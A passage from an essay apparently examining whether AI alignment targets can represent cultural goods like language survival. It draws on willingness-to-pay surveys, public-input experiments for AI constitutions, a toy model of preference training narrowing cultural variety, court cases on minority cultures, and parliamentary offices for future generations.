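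Ability to pay also distorts the sum, though its effect was fairly small in the Exxon Valdez survey. The coefficients that Carson and colleagues report imply that a household with twice the income would pay about 22% more, while someone who identified as a strong environmentalist would pay about 60% more than a similar person who did not. Only 17 of 1,043 people voted for an amount above 1% of their income. Income gaps are larger across the world. If the same relationship held between a household with \$100,000 a year and one with \$1,000, which nobody has shown, the richer household would count nearly four times as much in the sum.

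Asking what people would pay to keep something works worst for those who have most to lose. A speaker with savings of \$500 can't offer more than \$500 to keep her language, though she might refuse \$50,000 to give it up. For damage such as an oil spill, economic theory favours asking how much compensation people would accept. Researchers rarely ask this in surveys because respondents don't believe that a public good is theirs to sell, so they find the question implausible. An AI could avoid part of the problem by giving everyone an equal budget of influence instead of money, but the speaker would still have to use hers to keep what she already had.

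Both oil-spill surveys left out households where nobody spoke English. That matters little when the subject is seabirds, but a survey about a minority language that did the same would exclude the people who spoke nothing else. Children and people not yet born are also missing from the sum. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* explains that non-use value may come from a wish to preserve nature for future generations or from a sense of stewardship, so future people influence the total only to the extent that today's respondents care about them.

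Surveying future people, even if it were possible, wouldn't fully solve this, because their answers would depend on the decision the survey was supposed to inform. People in 2200 might pay a good deal to keep a language that had survived and was part of their country's life. If it had died out two centuries earlier, most of them might never have heard of it and would offer nothing.

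## Experiments on public input and on cultural diversity

The oil-spill surveys asked people what they would give up for a good the researchers had already chosen. Other researchers have asked members of the public how an AI system should behave. Participants in these studies could bring up the survival of a language, a tradition or an institution themselves, and readers can trace what each procedure did with such statements.

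### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran an early trial of public input in 2023 (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults with some familiarity with generative AI. Apart from that requirement, the sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that training couldn't act on, 275 remained.

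Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that both groups support at the same rate needs at least 85% support to pass. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one scores 0.70 and fails, although almost nine in ten participants support it.

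The threshold is much stricter than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. Neither group could add a principle without the other, so the smaller group could block one that most people wanted. A "pass" also lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" does, so a statement about small languages would fail if most Americans had no opinion about them.

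Two of the researchers' own examples dealt directly with collective goods. One was that an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement across the groups, so the researchers excluded both. They also left the model to resolve any trade-offs between the remaining principles.

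One of the 75 principles includes the statement that AI should "help communities flourish together", along with statements about the common good and peaceful dialogue. The researchers didn't weight the principles by importance, and others include choosing the more convenient response and the least scary one. A community might flourish because its members do well or because its way of life continues, and the votes can't show which meaning voters had in mind.

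Anthropic's own constitution, written by a handful of employees, told the model to avoid offending "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort". The examples that the researchers gave the public included respect for non-Western perspectives and support for democracy, but the finished public constitution, based on input from a thousand people, mentions neither. Its closest principle is about accepting people of different races, ages, religions and backgrounds, which concerns individuals rather than cultural traditions. A sample from another country might well have chosen differently.

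Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. None of the benchmarks measured an effect on communities. A short, vague principle can apparently affect a model's behavior, since the public model refused to tell a very scary story about death and the other model told one. But the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution.

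Other ways of choosing principles might serve minorities better. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the trial's procedure offers no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with many winners. Some rules for such elections are designed to give minorities a share of the seats, so a committed group might get a principle about languages adopted without persuading 85% of everyone else. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The two opposed statements about the common good could then both stay, marked as contested, though a developer would still have to decide how a model should act on them.

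### Interviews that turn claims into personal values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, think that votes on short statements mostly find agreement on vague ones. They list six comments that they say the earlier trial identified as shared values. At least one is unfairly included, because Huang and colleagues had rejected the statement that AI should not give advice. But the public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which is vague enough to support their complaint.

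To test their own method, moral graph elicitation, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three prompts that a user might give ChatGPT: the Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. GPT-4 interviewed each participant and summarized their value on a "values card".

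To judge which values were wiser, participants read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another. If a majority thought the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, the votes for A over B also count toward C's rank.

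This can bring a minority's experience to the top of the ranking. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more judgements came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. A few people who had lost their grandparents' language might persuade others in the same way. However, "Informed Autonomy" is only one value, and the stories were designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may come from how GPT-4 told them.

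The method is less open to claims about how a society should be. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another. When a participant makes such a statement, their interviewer asks about choices the participant has made. These questions are meant to keep out political slogans, which Edelman and colleagues say can capture systems that rely on unstructured text. The questions also change what people have said. In one example, a concern for authority and tradition becomes the question of whether a chatbot can help someone find people with more wisdom and life experience.

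The published transcript of one interview shows this change. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions about her own life, GPT-4 offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate hers. The interviewer assured her that the card was about her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians".

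The assurance is hard to reconcile with the graph's purpose, which is to guide a model's answers to everyone. Her original claim was also about what is true and sacred, whereas the card is about serving each user's beliefs. Something similar could happen to someone who says that a language must not die. If she were asked about her own choices, she might talk about singing to her grandchildren, and her card might be about having ChatGPT help users share songs with their families. She might like the card very much, but it would give a model no reason to help keep the language alive in a family that had stopped singing.

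Across the whole sample, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. The method also did better on such questions than two Polis exercises the researchers ran with 300 people each. These are good results for a process of about 15 minutes. They show that people recognized themselves in their cards, but the cards could still have left out what they said about anyone else.

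### Rankings from nineteen countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec, so some of this agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

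Participants could explain themselves in their native languages but had to read English, which excluded people who speak only a minority language, as the oil-spill surveys did. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a person ranking four answers to a question on another subject has little opportunity to say that a language matters.

OpenAI did not make every change to the Model Spec that participants favoured. Its reviewers also considered risks that the data couldn't show, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. The company explains that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences about specific prompts, not necessarily to consider broader social factors. A tailored political message may look helpful to the person who asked for it, but a million such messages could distort an election. Because manipulation harms individuals, a rule against it can be justified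 without appealing to a holistic good. But the reviewers had to raise the concern themselves because rankings of one answer at a time couldn't reveal it, and the same would be true of a concern for languages.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the same participants' responses in *CoVal*. Besides ranking answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The full version of the dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including many that conflict. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 contributes $10 \times 1 = 10$, and one that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes $5 \times 2 = 10$. A single participant who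 cared intensely about a tradition could therefore count as much as 16 who cared moderately about something else.

The core version lacks that protection. It keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes explaining the local reasons for the practice and the Islamic context in which people accept it. The core criteria are a neutral tone, verifiable economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. An answer could meet all four without explaining what the practice means to the people who follow it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

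Language models may add to this loss when they summarize what people say. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives, and that the order of the contributions affects the summary.

### When users gain and variety shrinks

Even if every participant's values survived this process, a system trained to satisfy users could still make a culture more uniform. Suppose that 55% of the people who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story prefer the style of national television and 45% prefer the style of their own region. The chatbot starts by using each style half the time and can't tell who prefers which. Fitting a reward model to the users' comparisons gives the television style a score that is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The harder developers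 then train the chatbot towards high scores (a larger $\beta$ in the formula for further training), the more often it uses the television style:

| Training strength $\beta$ | Stories in the television style | Users who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 88% | 53.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 55% |

Average satisfaction is highest when the regional style has disappeared. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training, which makes a 55–45 preference look unanimous. The comparisons then contain no minority votes to limit the gap between the two options' scores.

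In this example 45% of users lose out, so a target that cared about the worst-off might object. It would have no objection if everyone gained. Suppose that 100 people each write a story, and that the stories have 100 different plots and an average rating of 6 out of 10. With an assistant, every writer's rating rises by 1, but the stories now share ten plots. A score built from user satisfaction misses the change for the following reasons:

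1. The score takes one number from each writer, which depends only on how satisfied that writer is with his or her own story.
2. Every one of those numbers has gone up.
3. A sum, an average or a rule that looks only at the lowest number therefore goes up too.
4. How much the stories resemble one another isn't a fact about any single story, so the score would be the same with 100 plots as with ten.

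The two towns with different traditions presented the same difficulty. The score would reflect the change if writers minded having the same plot as their neighbours, or if the developers asked readers to judge the whole collection. But a writer who sees only her own story cannot know that nine others share its plot.

Human raters in Huang and colleagues' trial found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. But when the researchers compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because the public model declined to give opinions more often, so the gap isn't evidence that one culture was displacing another. The trial does show that people can find two systems equally helpful even when one reflects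 the country's range of opinion less well.

In CoVal's validation study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The full set of criteria put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, and the core set did so 76% of the time, so discarding most of the minority criteria did not reduce agreement with the crowd's ranking. But the answers were all versions of one that the crowd already liked, so they may not have differed in the respects that the discarded criteria covered.

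An experiment to test whether an assistant makes writing more uniform would have to assign people at random to write with or without it, have readers rate each piece, and separately measure how similar the pieces are. Measuring cultural change would also require comparing writers from different cultures, since their work could converge on the style of one culture. A single session can't show whether people would keep the assistant's style when writing alone or get tired of it.

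A welfarist could accept such a result and still deny that variety is a holistic good. Readers may get bored by the tenth similar story, and writers may have fewer ideas to borrow from each other. Ratings collected over several years might detect these losses to individuals. To separate those losses from any value variety has in itself, we would need a case in which the stories became more alike and nobody was ever worse off. Researchers can't establish such a case by experiment, because they can't follow everyone who might later have enjoyed the missing stories.

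The narrowing may also depend on the particular model or prompt. Huang and colleagues used a model from 2023, and developers have changed their training methods since. An assistant that used each family's preferred style could satisfy everyone in the bedtime example and keep both styles in use. One that offered different plots to different writers might raise every rating without making the stories more alike. But if an assistant that preserved variety and one that reduced it earned the same ratings, a developer who looked only at ratings would have no reason to choose the first.

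## Court cases on protecting a culture from its own members' choices

Laws that protect a culture usually coerce someone, unlike a writing assistant that steers everyone towards the same ten plots. Some of the people affected by these laws have gone to court. Their cases are useful evidence because judges have to establish what each side stands to lose, and who has the power to decide, before they can rule.

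The philosopher Will Kymlicka's distinction between *external protections* and *internal restrictions* helps in comparing the cases. External protections shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, for example by reserving land that outsiders can't buy. Internal restrictions stop a group's own members from questioning or abandoning its customs. Kymlicka supports many external protections and opposes internal restrictions. He values a culture for helping individuals choose how to live, because its language and history make some options meaningful to them. A group that preserves its culture by taking choices away from its members therefore damages what he values the culture for. His theory doesn't require any holistic goods.

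### Two more years of school

Wisconsin used to require children to attend school until they were 16. According to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, two Old Order Amish fathers and one from the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade. The United States Supreme Court ruled for the parents in 1972. The National Constitution Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* quotes the majority, which called the law's effect on the parents' religious practice "not only severe, but inescapable" because it threatened them with criminal penalties for following their beliefs.

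According to a case summary on Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, Chief Justice Warren Burger also believed that most Amish children grew up to be self-sufficient and that nothing in the record showed any danger to their health or safety. But such evidence mostly describes people who stayed. A woman who leaves the community at 20 with eight years of schooling may do much worse, and she would suffer most of the harm from the ruling.

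Justice William O. Douglas agreed with the judgment only as it applied to Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, and dissented as to the other children, who had not testified. Foster (2009), in *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, quotes his complaint that the Court's opinions were "full of talk" about parents' power when children have constitutional interests of their own. Three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed with him.

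Douglas's point makes the case hard to classify. For parents who want to raise their children in their faith, the exemption is an external protection against the state. For a 15-year-old who would like to stay at school, it helps her community restrict her. Nobody can tell which it is for a particular child without asking her, and her answer at 14 will partly reflect how her parents raised her. Two years of high school would also influence her wishes, so the state's rule doesn't simply leave her free to choose either.

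### Membership at Santa Clara

The children had a more obvious grievance in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in northern New Mexico that had existed for more than 600 years. In 1939 the tribe adopted a rule that granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but denied it to the children of women who did. Martinez married a Navajo man two years later. Their children grew up on the reservation, spoke the Tewa language and, in the trial court's view, were Santa Clarans in every practical cultural sense. But they couldn't vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after her death.

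Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 Act that requires tribes to give people the equal protection of tribal laws. The trial court ruled for the tribe. It held that the rule reflected patriarchal values that still mattered in tribal life, and that control over membership was basic to the tribe's survival. It said that overriding the tribe, even for good reasons, would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed because it found the rule fairly new and a poor guide to who was culturally Santa Claran.

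The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that Congress had let federal courts enforce the Act only by hearing petitions from people a tribe had detained. Anyone with a different complaint had to take it to the tribe's own institutions. Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, objected that at Santa Clara the same council made the laws and judged disputes about them.

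An instruction to protect Santa Clara's culture could support different results in this case, depending on which holistic good is meant. About 1,200 members lived on the reservation, and the rule excluded young people who spoke Tewa and took part in tribal life. A target with a holistic term for the survival of Tewa would probably have favoured admitting them. A term for the tribe's self-government would have favoured leaving the decision to the council, and a term for its patriarchal traditions would have favoured the rule.

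Pueblo members voted "overwhelmingly" to change the rule and left the council to work out the details, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012). This supports the trial court's belief that the people of Santa Clara could best decide which traditions to keep. But the vote came 34 years after the Supreme Court's decision, and Martinez's children were already adults when the Court ruled. Respecting the tribe's right to settle the question meant that the old rule continued to harm them in the meantime.

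### Returning to Tobique

Sandra Lovelace grew up as a registered Maliseet Indian, a legal status under Canada's Indian Act. She lost that status in 1970 when she married a man who wasn't Indian, though a Maliseet man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept his. After the marriage broke up, she moved back to the Tobique Reserve with her children, but she had no legal right to live there. The band council refused her a new house because it gave priority to registered Indians. According to a submission on her behalf, she could stay only because band members had threatened to use force if the authorities tried to remove her.

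She complained to the Human Rights Committee, a United Nations body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Canada admitted the Act needed reform but defended it as a way to protect the Indian minority. The rule dated from 1869, when people thought non-Indian husbands threatened reserve farmland more than non-Indian wives did. Canada also said it couldn't change the law without consulting Indians, who disagreed among themselves about equal rights.

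According to statistics that Canada supplied, an average of 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men between 1965 and 1978, while 1,012 married Indian men. So a rule meant to preserve a people took Indian status from about a third of the women who married, or more than 7,000 over the whole period.

In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Human Rights Committee considered how losing her status still affected Lovelace, not whether Canada had been wrong to take it away in 1970, because the Covenant had bound Canada only since 1976. Article 27 of the Covenant gives members of a minority the right to enjoy their culture and use their language "in community with the other members of their group". Lovelace had no such community outside Tobique. The committee accepted that a government may limit who lives on a reserve to protect the group's resources and identity. But it found that excluding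 Lovelace was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, and that Canada had violated Article 27. Canada later recognized her right, according to a note in IILJ's *Lovelace v. Canada* (2016).

Article 27 protects something that nobody can enjoy alone, but the right belongs to individuals. If every Maliseet had stopped wanting to live as a Maliseet, nobody could have objected under the article. The committee accepted that protecting the tribe's identity could justify limiting an individual's rights. It didn't need to decide whether that identity was valuable in itself or only for the people who shared it, because excluding Lovelace wasn't necessary to preserve it either way.

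The case also challenges Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions, because the rule was both. It protected land from outsiders by expelling women who had married them. Kymlicka can reply that the band could have kept its land by refusing membership to non-Indian husbands, without taking membership away from their wives. That seems right, and it suggests testing such rules by asking whether the group could get the same protection without restricting its own members.

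### Women and people of mixed descent

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued that defenders of group rights give too little attention to differences of power within groups. Cultural traditions often concern marriage, children and the home, so the burden of preserving them tends to fall on women, while men usually speak for the group. Much of the control over women happens in private, where a court looking for formal restrictions won't find it. She suggested that some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed.

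The cases of Martinez and Lovelace fit the first part of Okin's argument well, since a man in either woman's position would have lost nothing. They don't fit her suggestion about cultures dying out, because neither woman wanted to leave her culture. Martinez wanted her children to have a full place in the pueblo, and Lovelace wanted to live among the Maliseet. The rule that excluded Lovelace came from the Canadian Parliament, and she denied that Indian families had traditionally traced descent through men. Outsiders can therefore impose their own idea of a culture and then defend it as the culture's tradition. The best response to Okin may be to give women more say in deciding which traditions to keep, and she too wanted women to take part in such decisions.

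Jeremy Waldron argued that people can build good lives from pieces of many cultures, so needing meaningful options doesn't mean that each person needs one intact culture. Trying to keep a culture pure also stops the borrowing and quarrelling through which cultures normally change. Audrey Martinez, who had a Navajo father and spoke Tewa, had a life that didn't fit within one culture. The membership rule recognized only members and non-members, and it made her a non-member of the community she lived in.

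Kymlicka replies that people can borrow a great deal and still rely on a culture of their own, usually one with its own language and institutions, to make sense of what they borrow. French speakers don't stop being French speakers by reading Russian novels. But when a language with a thousand speakers comes into contact with one that has a hundred million, the two rarely mix evenly, and later generations can't draw on a language that nobody taught them. This is a good reason to protect small languages from being displaced by larger ones, but not to keep out people like Audrey Martinez, who were helping to keep a small language in use.

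### French in Quebec

Quebec's Charter of the French Language, usually known as Bill 101, dates from 1977. Its main rule for schools, according to Head Topics' *Quebec Plans 2027 Bill to Reform French Language Charter*, is that children of French speakers and of people whose first language is neither French nor English must attend French-language primary and secondary schools within the public network. Only children with a certificate of eligibility can attend English ones. The rule also restricts the French-speaking majority, though much of the public argument is about English speakers and immigrants. A French-speaking couple who think their daughter would do better in an English public school can't send her there without a certificate, while English-speaking neighbours whose child has one can choose either language.

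In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had violated freedom of expression by requiring commercial signs to be in French only. The province could get around such rulings by using section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override certain rights for up to five years at a time. CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) explains that *Ford* allowed legislatures to use the clause without justifying their decision.

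Bill 96, which Quebec enacted on 1 June 2022, strengthened the language charter and invoked the override. One effect, described in Mondaq's *Bill 96*, was to make things harder for someone who was helping to achieve the law's aim. Since 2005 Chantal Larouche had run a business that helped companies switch to French and dealt with the language office for them. Under the new law, the office will deal only with a company's own management, so it now refuses to talk to her about her clients. A court found the office's reading of the law reasonable, and the case went to appeal.

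It also affected voting. Before the provincial election of October 2026, the government planned to send voters election information cards in French only, with a code they could scan to read the information in English. A judge ordered bilingual cards. Laval News' *Quebec civil court judge forces government to issue bilingual election information cards* quotes a campaigner for bilingualism who said that the English speakers who most needed the cards were old or poor and often had no smartphone. The campaigner's group also has a broader challenge to Bill 96, which has been pending for more than two years.

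In November 2026, the Supreme Court ruled on Bill 21, which bans teachers and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Bill 96, the language law, depends on the same override. According to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Torys, all seven judges agreed that Quebec had used the override validly. Three thought a legislature only has to follow the correct form, three thought it could never use the override to extinguish rights permanently, and one left the point open. Four held that courts may still declare that a law violates rights while the override keeps it in force, although the Court made no such declaration here. Lawyers interviewed for Mach's *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (2026) think this could lead to more challenges.

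Three judges would have gone further and struck down the ban on religious symbols because it disproportionately affected Muslim women. This resembles Okin's worry, except that here the majority population was protecting its own idea of a common culture, and the burden fell on women in a minority.

The next dispute will probably be about colleges. The Parti Québécois, which won a minority government in October 2026, plans a bill in 2027 to extend the school rule to CEGEPs, the colleges that students usually enter at 17. It also intends to renew Bill 96's override, which expires in June 2027. *Le commissaire à la langue française en faveur de la loi 101* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the province's language commissioner supports applying the rule to CEGEPs. The Conservatives and Québec solidaire object that adults should choose for themselves, and the Liberals also doubt that the change would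 produce more French speakers. Several parties thus accept the rule for children but not for adults, although a law that shapes children's habits may affect their lives far more than one that applies to them at 17.

It is hard to measure whether these laws have changed what people speak. A rule about schools changes the language children use in class, but Quebec wants people to keep living in French even when nothing requires it. Population changes can also distort the results. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people in a town speak French at home, and ten of the others leave because they dislike the law. The French-speaking share rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has learned French or decided to keep it. A fair test would follow similar families, some subject to the rule and some not, and compare which languages their children speak as adults.

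Politicians' claims are a poor substitute for such a test. Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon said in a speech that Quebec was in linguistic decline within Canada (Global News, *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa*). If he is right, half a century of Bill 101 hasn't stopped the decline, though French might have declined faster without it. He also has a political reason to say so, since he wants Quebec to become independent.

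### Making future speakers

The premier said that he wanted to "ensure the continued existence of a French-speaking people". Charles Taylor defended Quebec's policy in similar terms. Making French available to people who already want it could still let the language disappear if their grandchildren lost interest. Taylor pointed out that Quebec's laws try to ensure that a community will want to use French in the future, and so help to create its members. He thought a liberal society could adopt this goal if it protected fundamental rights and respected people who didn't share it.

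Whether a government may restrict people's choices to protect their culture depends heavily on which rights count as fundamental. Taylor distinguished basic liberties from important privileges that a government may restrict for good reasons, and he put the language of commercial signs in the second category. The judges in *Ford* treated it as a matter of free expression. Neither classification follows from the value of French, since someone could believe that the language's survival is a great good and still think that shopkeepers should choose the language of their signs.

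Jürgen Habermas replied that we can't conserve cultures as we conserve species, because a culture continues only if its members find it worth continuing. The state can give them the chance to continue it, but if it guarantees the culture's survival, it takes away the freedom that each generation must have to examine its traditions and reject them.

This is a strong objection to any promise that a culture will survive regardless of what its members later want. It is less decisive against teaching children in French. A public school has to teach in some language, so the state can't be neutral about language as it perhaps can about religion. The freedom to refuse a language also depends on having had a chance to learn it. In the village, a child who grows up with both languages can drop either later, while one who grows up with only the majority language can't really choose the old one, especially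 after its last speakers have died. Habermas's principle may therefore support raising one more generation bilingually.

But the same argument will apply to every later generation. If parents always have to pass on the language so that their children can decide, nobody is ever free to let it go. Habermas would presumably say that parents may judge for themselves whether giving their children that choice is worth the effort, which seems closer to his view than an endless duty to preserve options.

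Quebec's legislature must renew the override every five years, which gives each electorate, though not each parent, something like a right of refusal. In the *CityNews* report on the hearing, the law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron points out that people in a minority may never be able to vote a government out over a law that affects only them. English speakers in Quebec also have a culture to lose. In Global News' *Quebec’s anglophones approach PQ win with optimism, skepticism*, a leader of one of their organizations says that education matters for their community's "vitality", much as the government says about French. A rule that protects French can weaken English institutions within Quebec, even though English is in no danger in North America.

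### Disagreement and unanimity

In all four disputes, members of the culture disagreed with each other, or nobody had asked them what they wanted. Describing any of these disputes as a conflict between a culture and its members would hide the fact that both sides had members. Some people on the reserve supported Lovelace, though its council wouldn't house her. Santa Clara's council opposed Martinez, but the pueblo's members later voted for what she had asked for. Parents in Quebec disagree about schools, and Douglas objected that the Amish children might disagree with their parents.

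Their options for leaving also differed. French-speaking parents with enough money can use a private school outside the public network or move to another province. An Amish teenager can leave without anyone's permission but with little education. Lovelace could live elsewhere in Canada, but only by giving up the community she wanted to live in. A right to leave protects people who would rather live differently, but not those who want to belong on fairer terms. It can even help the people in charge, who can tell anyone who objects to the rules to leave.

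The cases probably make disagreement look more common than it is, because a lawsuit needs someone who objects and someone who resists. A community that quietly agrees to give up its language never appears in the law reports, and neither do most people who dislike a rule but obey it or move away without complaining. We therefore can't use four well-known cases to estimate how often a culture's members agree.

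These arguments are at least much harder to apply to the village where everybody would let the language go. For Kymlicka, keeping it would protect no member's choices, and Habermas would say that the villagers had used their freedom to refuse it. Even Taylor's defence of Quebec concerns a society that has made its own survival a goal. Someone outside the village would have to want the language kept and impose the burden on people who all preferred to avoid it. None of the rulings supports that. They don't show that the language would be worthless either, because every judge could decide by weighing the claims of people who cared about the culture, and never had to ask what it would be worth if nobody did.

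## Offices and guardians that speak for those who cannot

A court needs somebody to bring a case, and nobody in the village would bring one for the language. Future people and rivers can't bring one either. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that "dedicated others" might represent small children and animals in decisions about AI, and a few countries have created public offices on a similar principle. The office-holder argues on behalf of those who can't, and ministers or officials decide how much those arguments matter in each case, so nobody has to choose a number like $h$ in advance.

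A seat raises the same difficulty as a weight, though. Suppose that keeping the language would lower the villagers' total welfare by 30 units and benefit nobody. If a guardian's speech persuades the government to keep the language anyway, the government has acted as if $h$ were more than 30. If no speech could persuade it to accept any such loss, it is acting as if $h$ were zero. But a seat does require the guardian to give reasons each time, and other people can answer them.

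### Israel and the power to delay

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, which the commission wrote before it closed, includes a translation of the law. Parliamentary staff sent the commissioner every bill, and he chose the ones that might seriously affect later generations. Committees had to invite him to their debates on those bills, and a summary of his opinion went to the whole parliament. He could also demand information from ministries, local authorities and state companies. The law listed twelve subjects, from natural resources to demography, but not culture or language. A Knesset committee could add others.

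The Speaker appointed the commissioner for five years, with a committee's approval. Three members of the Knesset and three academics recommended the candidates, who had to have stayed out of party politics for two years. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee.

Shoham couldn't vote against anything, but committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes this power of delay as perhaps his most significant. Delay could win concessions. Suppose a bill is worth 10 to a minister, who has a 90% chance of passing it this month but only a 50% chance if it has to wait. Holding out for the full bill is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ to him. If the commissioner will let a weaker version worth 6 go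 ahead at once, accepting it is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so the minister does better by compromising. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto over law-making.

Shoham says he rarely used the power, and then only behind the scenes, because delays risked antagonizing everyone. That makes his influence hard to trace. The commission's paper mentions several environmental bills he promoted and his seat on a steering committee that set up a mandatory pension law after the pension funds had run into deficit. It doesn't identify any bill he stopped.

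The commission closed in 2006, after a single term. According to the foundation, members of the Knesset objected to its cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it had failed to separate providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". The complaint has some force, even if a politician who disliked the delays had a motive to make it. The commissioner could calculate a pension deficit without making many moral judgements, but to decide whether a new road was worth the open land it would cover, he needed some idea of what later generations ought to have.

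### Hungary's demoted ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created its own commissioner in 2007. CONVERGE attributes this largely to lobbying by the non-profit Védegylet and strong support from the country's president. Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp in May 2008, and by December he had about 40 staff. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes his powers as strong and very specific. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, he could use the constitutional right to a healthy environment to stop environmentally damaging legislation.

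Hungary's ombudsman for future generations could not protect his own office. The constitution adopted in 2011 included responsibilities to descendants, but from January 2012 their representative was only a deputy to the general ombudsman. The general ombudsman now nominates the deputy, whom parliament must elect by a two-thirds majority. Gyula Bándi won by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights maintains in *The Role of the Ombudsman* that the main approach survived the merger. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, also thinks the Hungarian model has influenced environmental protection in Hungary.

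The Hungarian office has spoken mostly for the environment. Johnson and Asquith, who interviewed Fülöp in 2010, described his mission as ensuring that the environment was sustainable. Bándi had founded a training programme for environmental lawyers, and at his hearing he emphasized animal protection, air pollution, soil and energy efficiency. Wider work on these offices has the same emphasis. For example, *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of climate change. An environmental focus may be reasonable, since a right to a healthy environment gives an ombudsman something to enforce. But people in 2100 will also inherit debts, schools and languages, and an environmental lawyer may be less likely to notice what is happening to those.

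### A Welsh motorway

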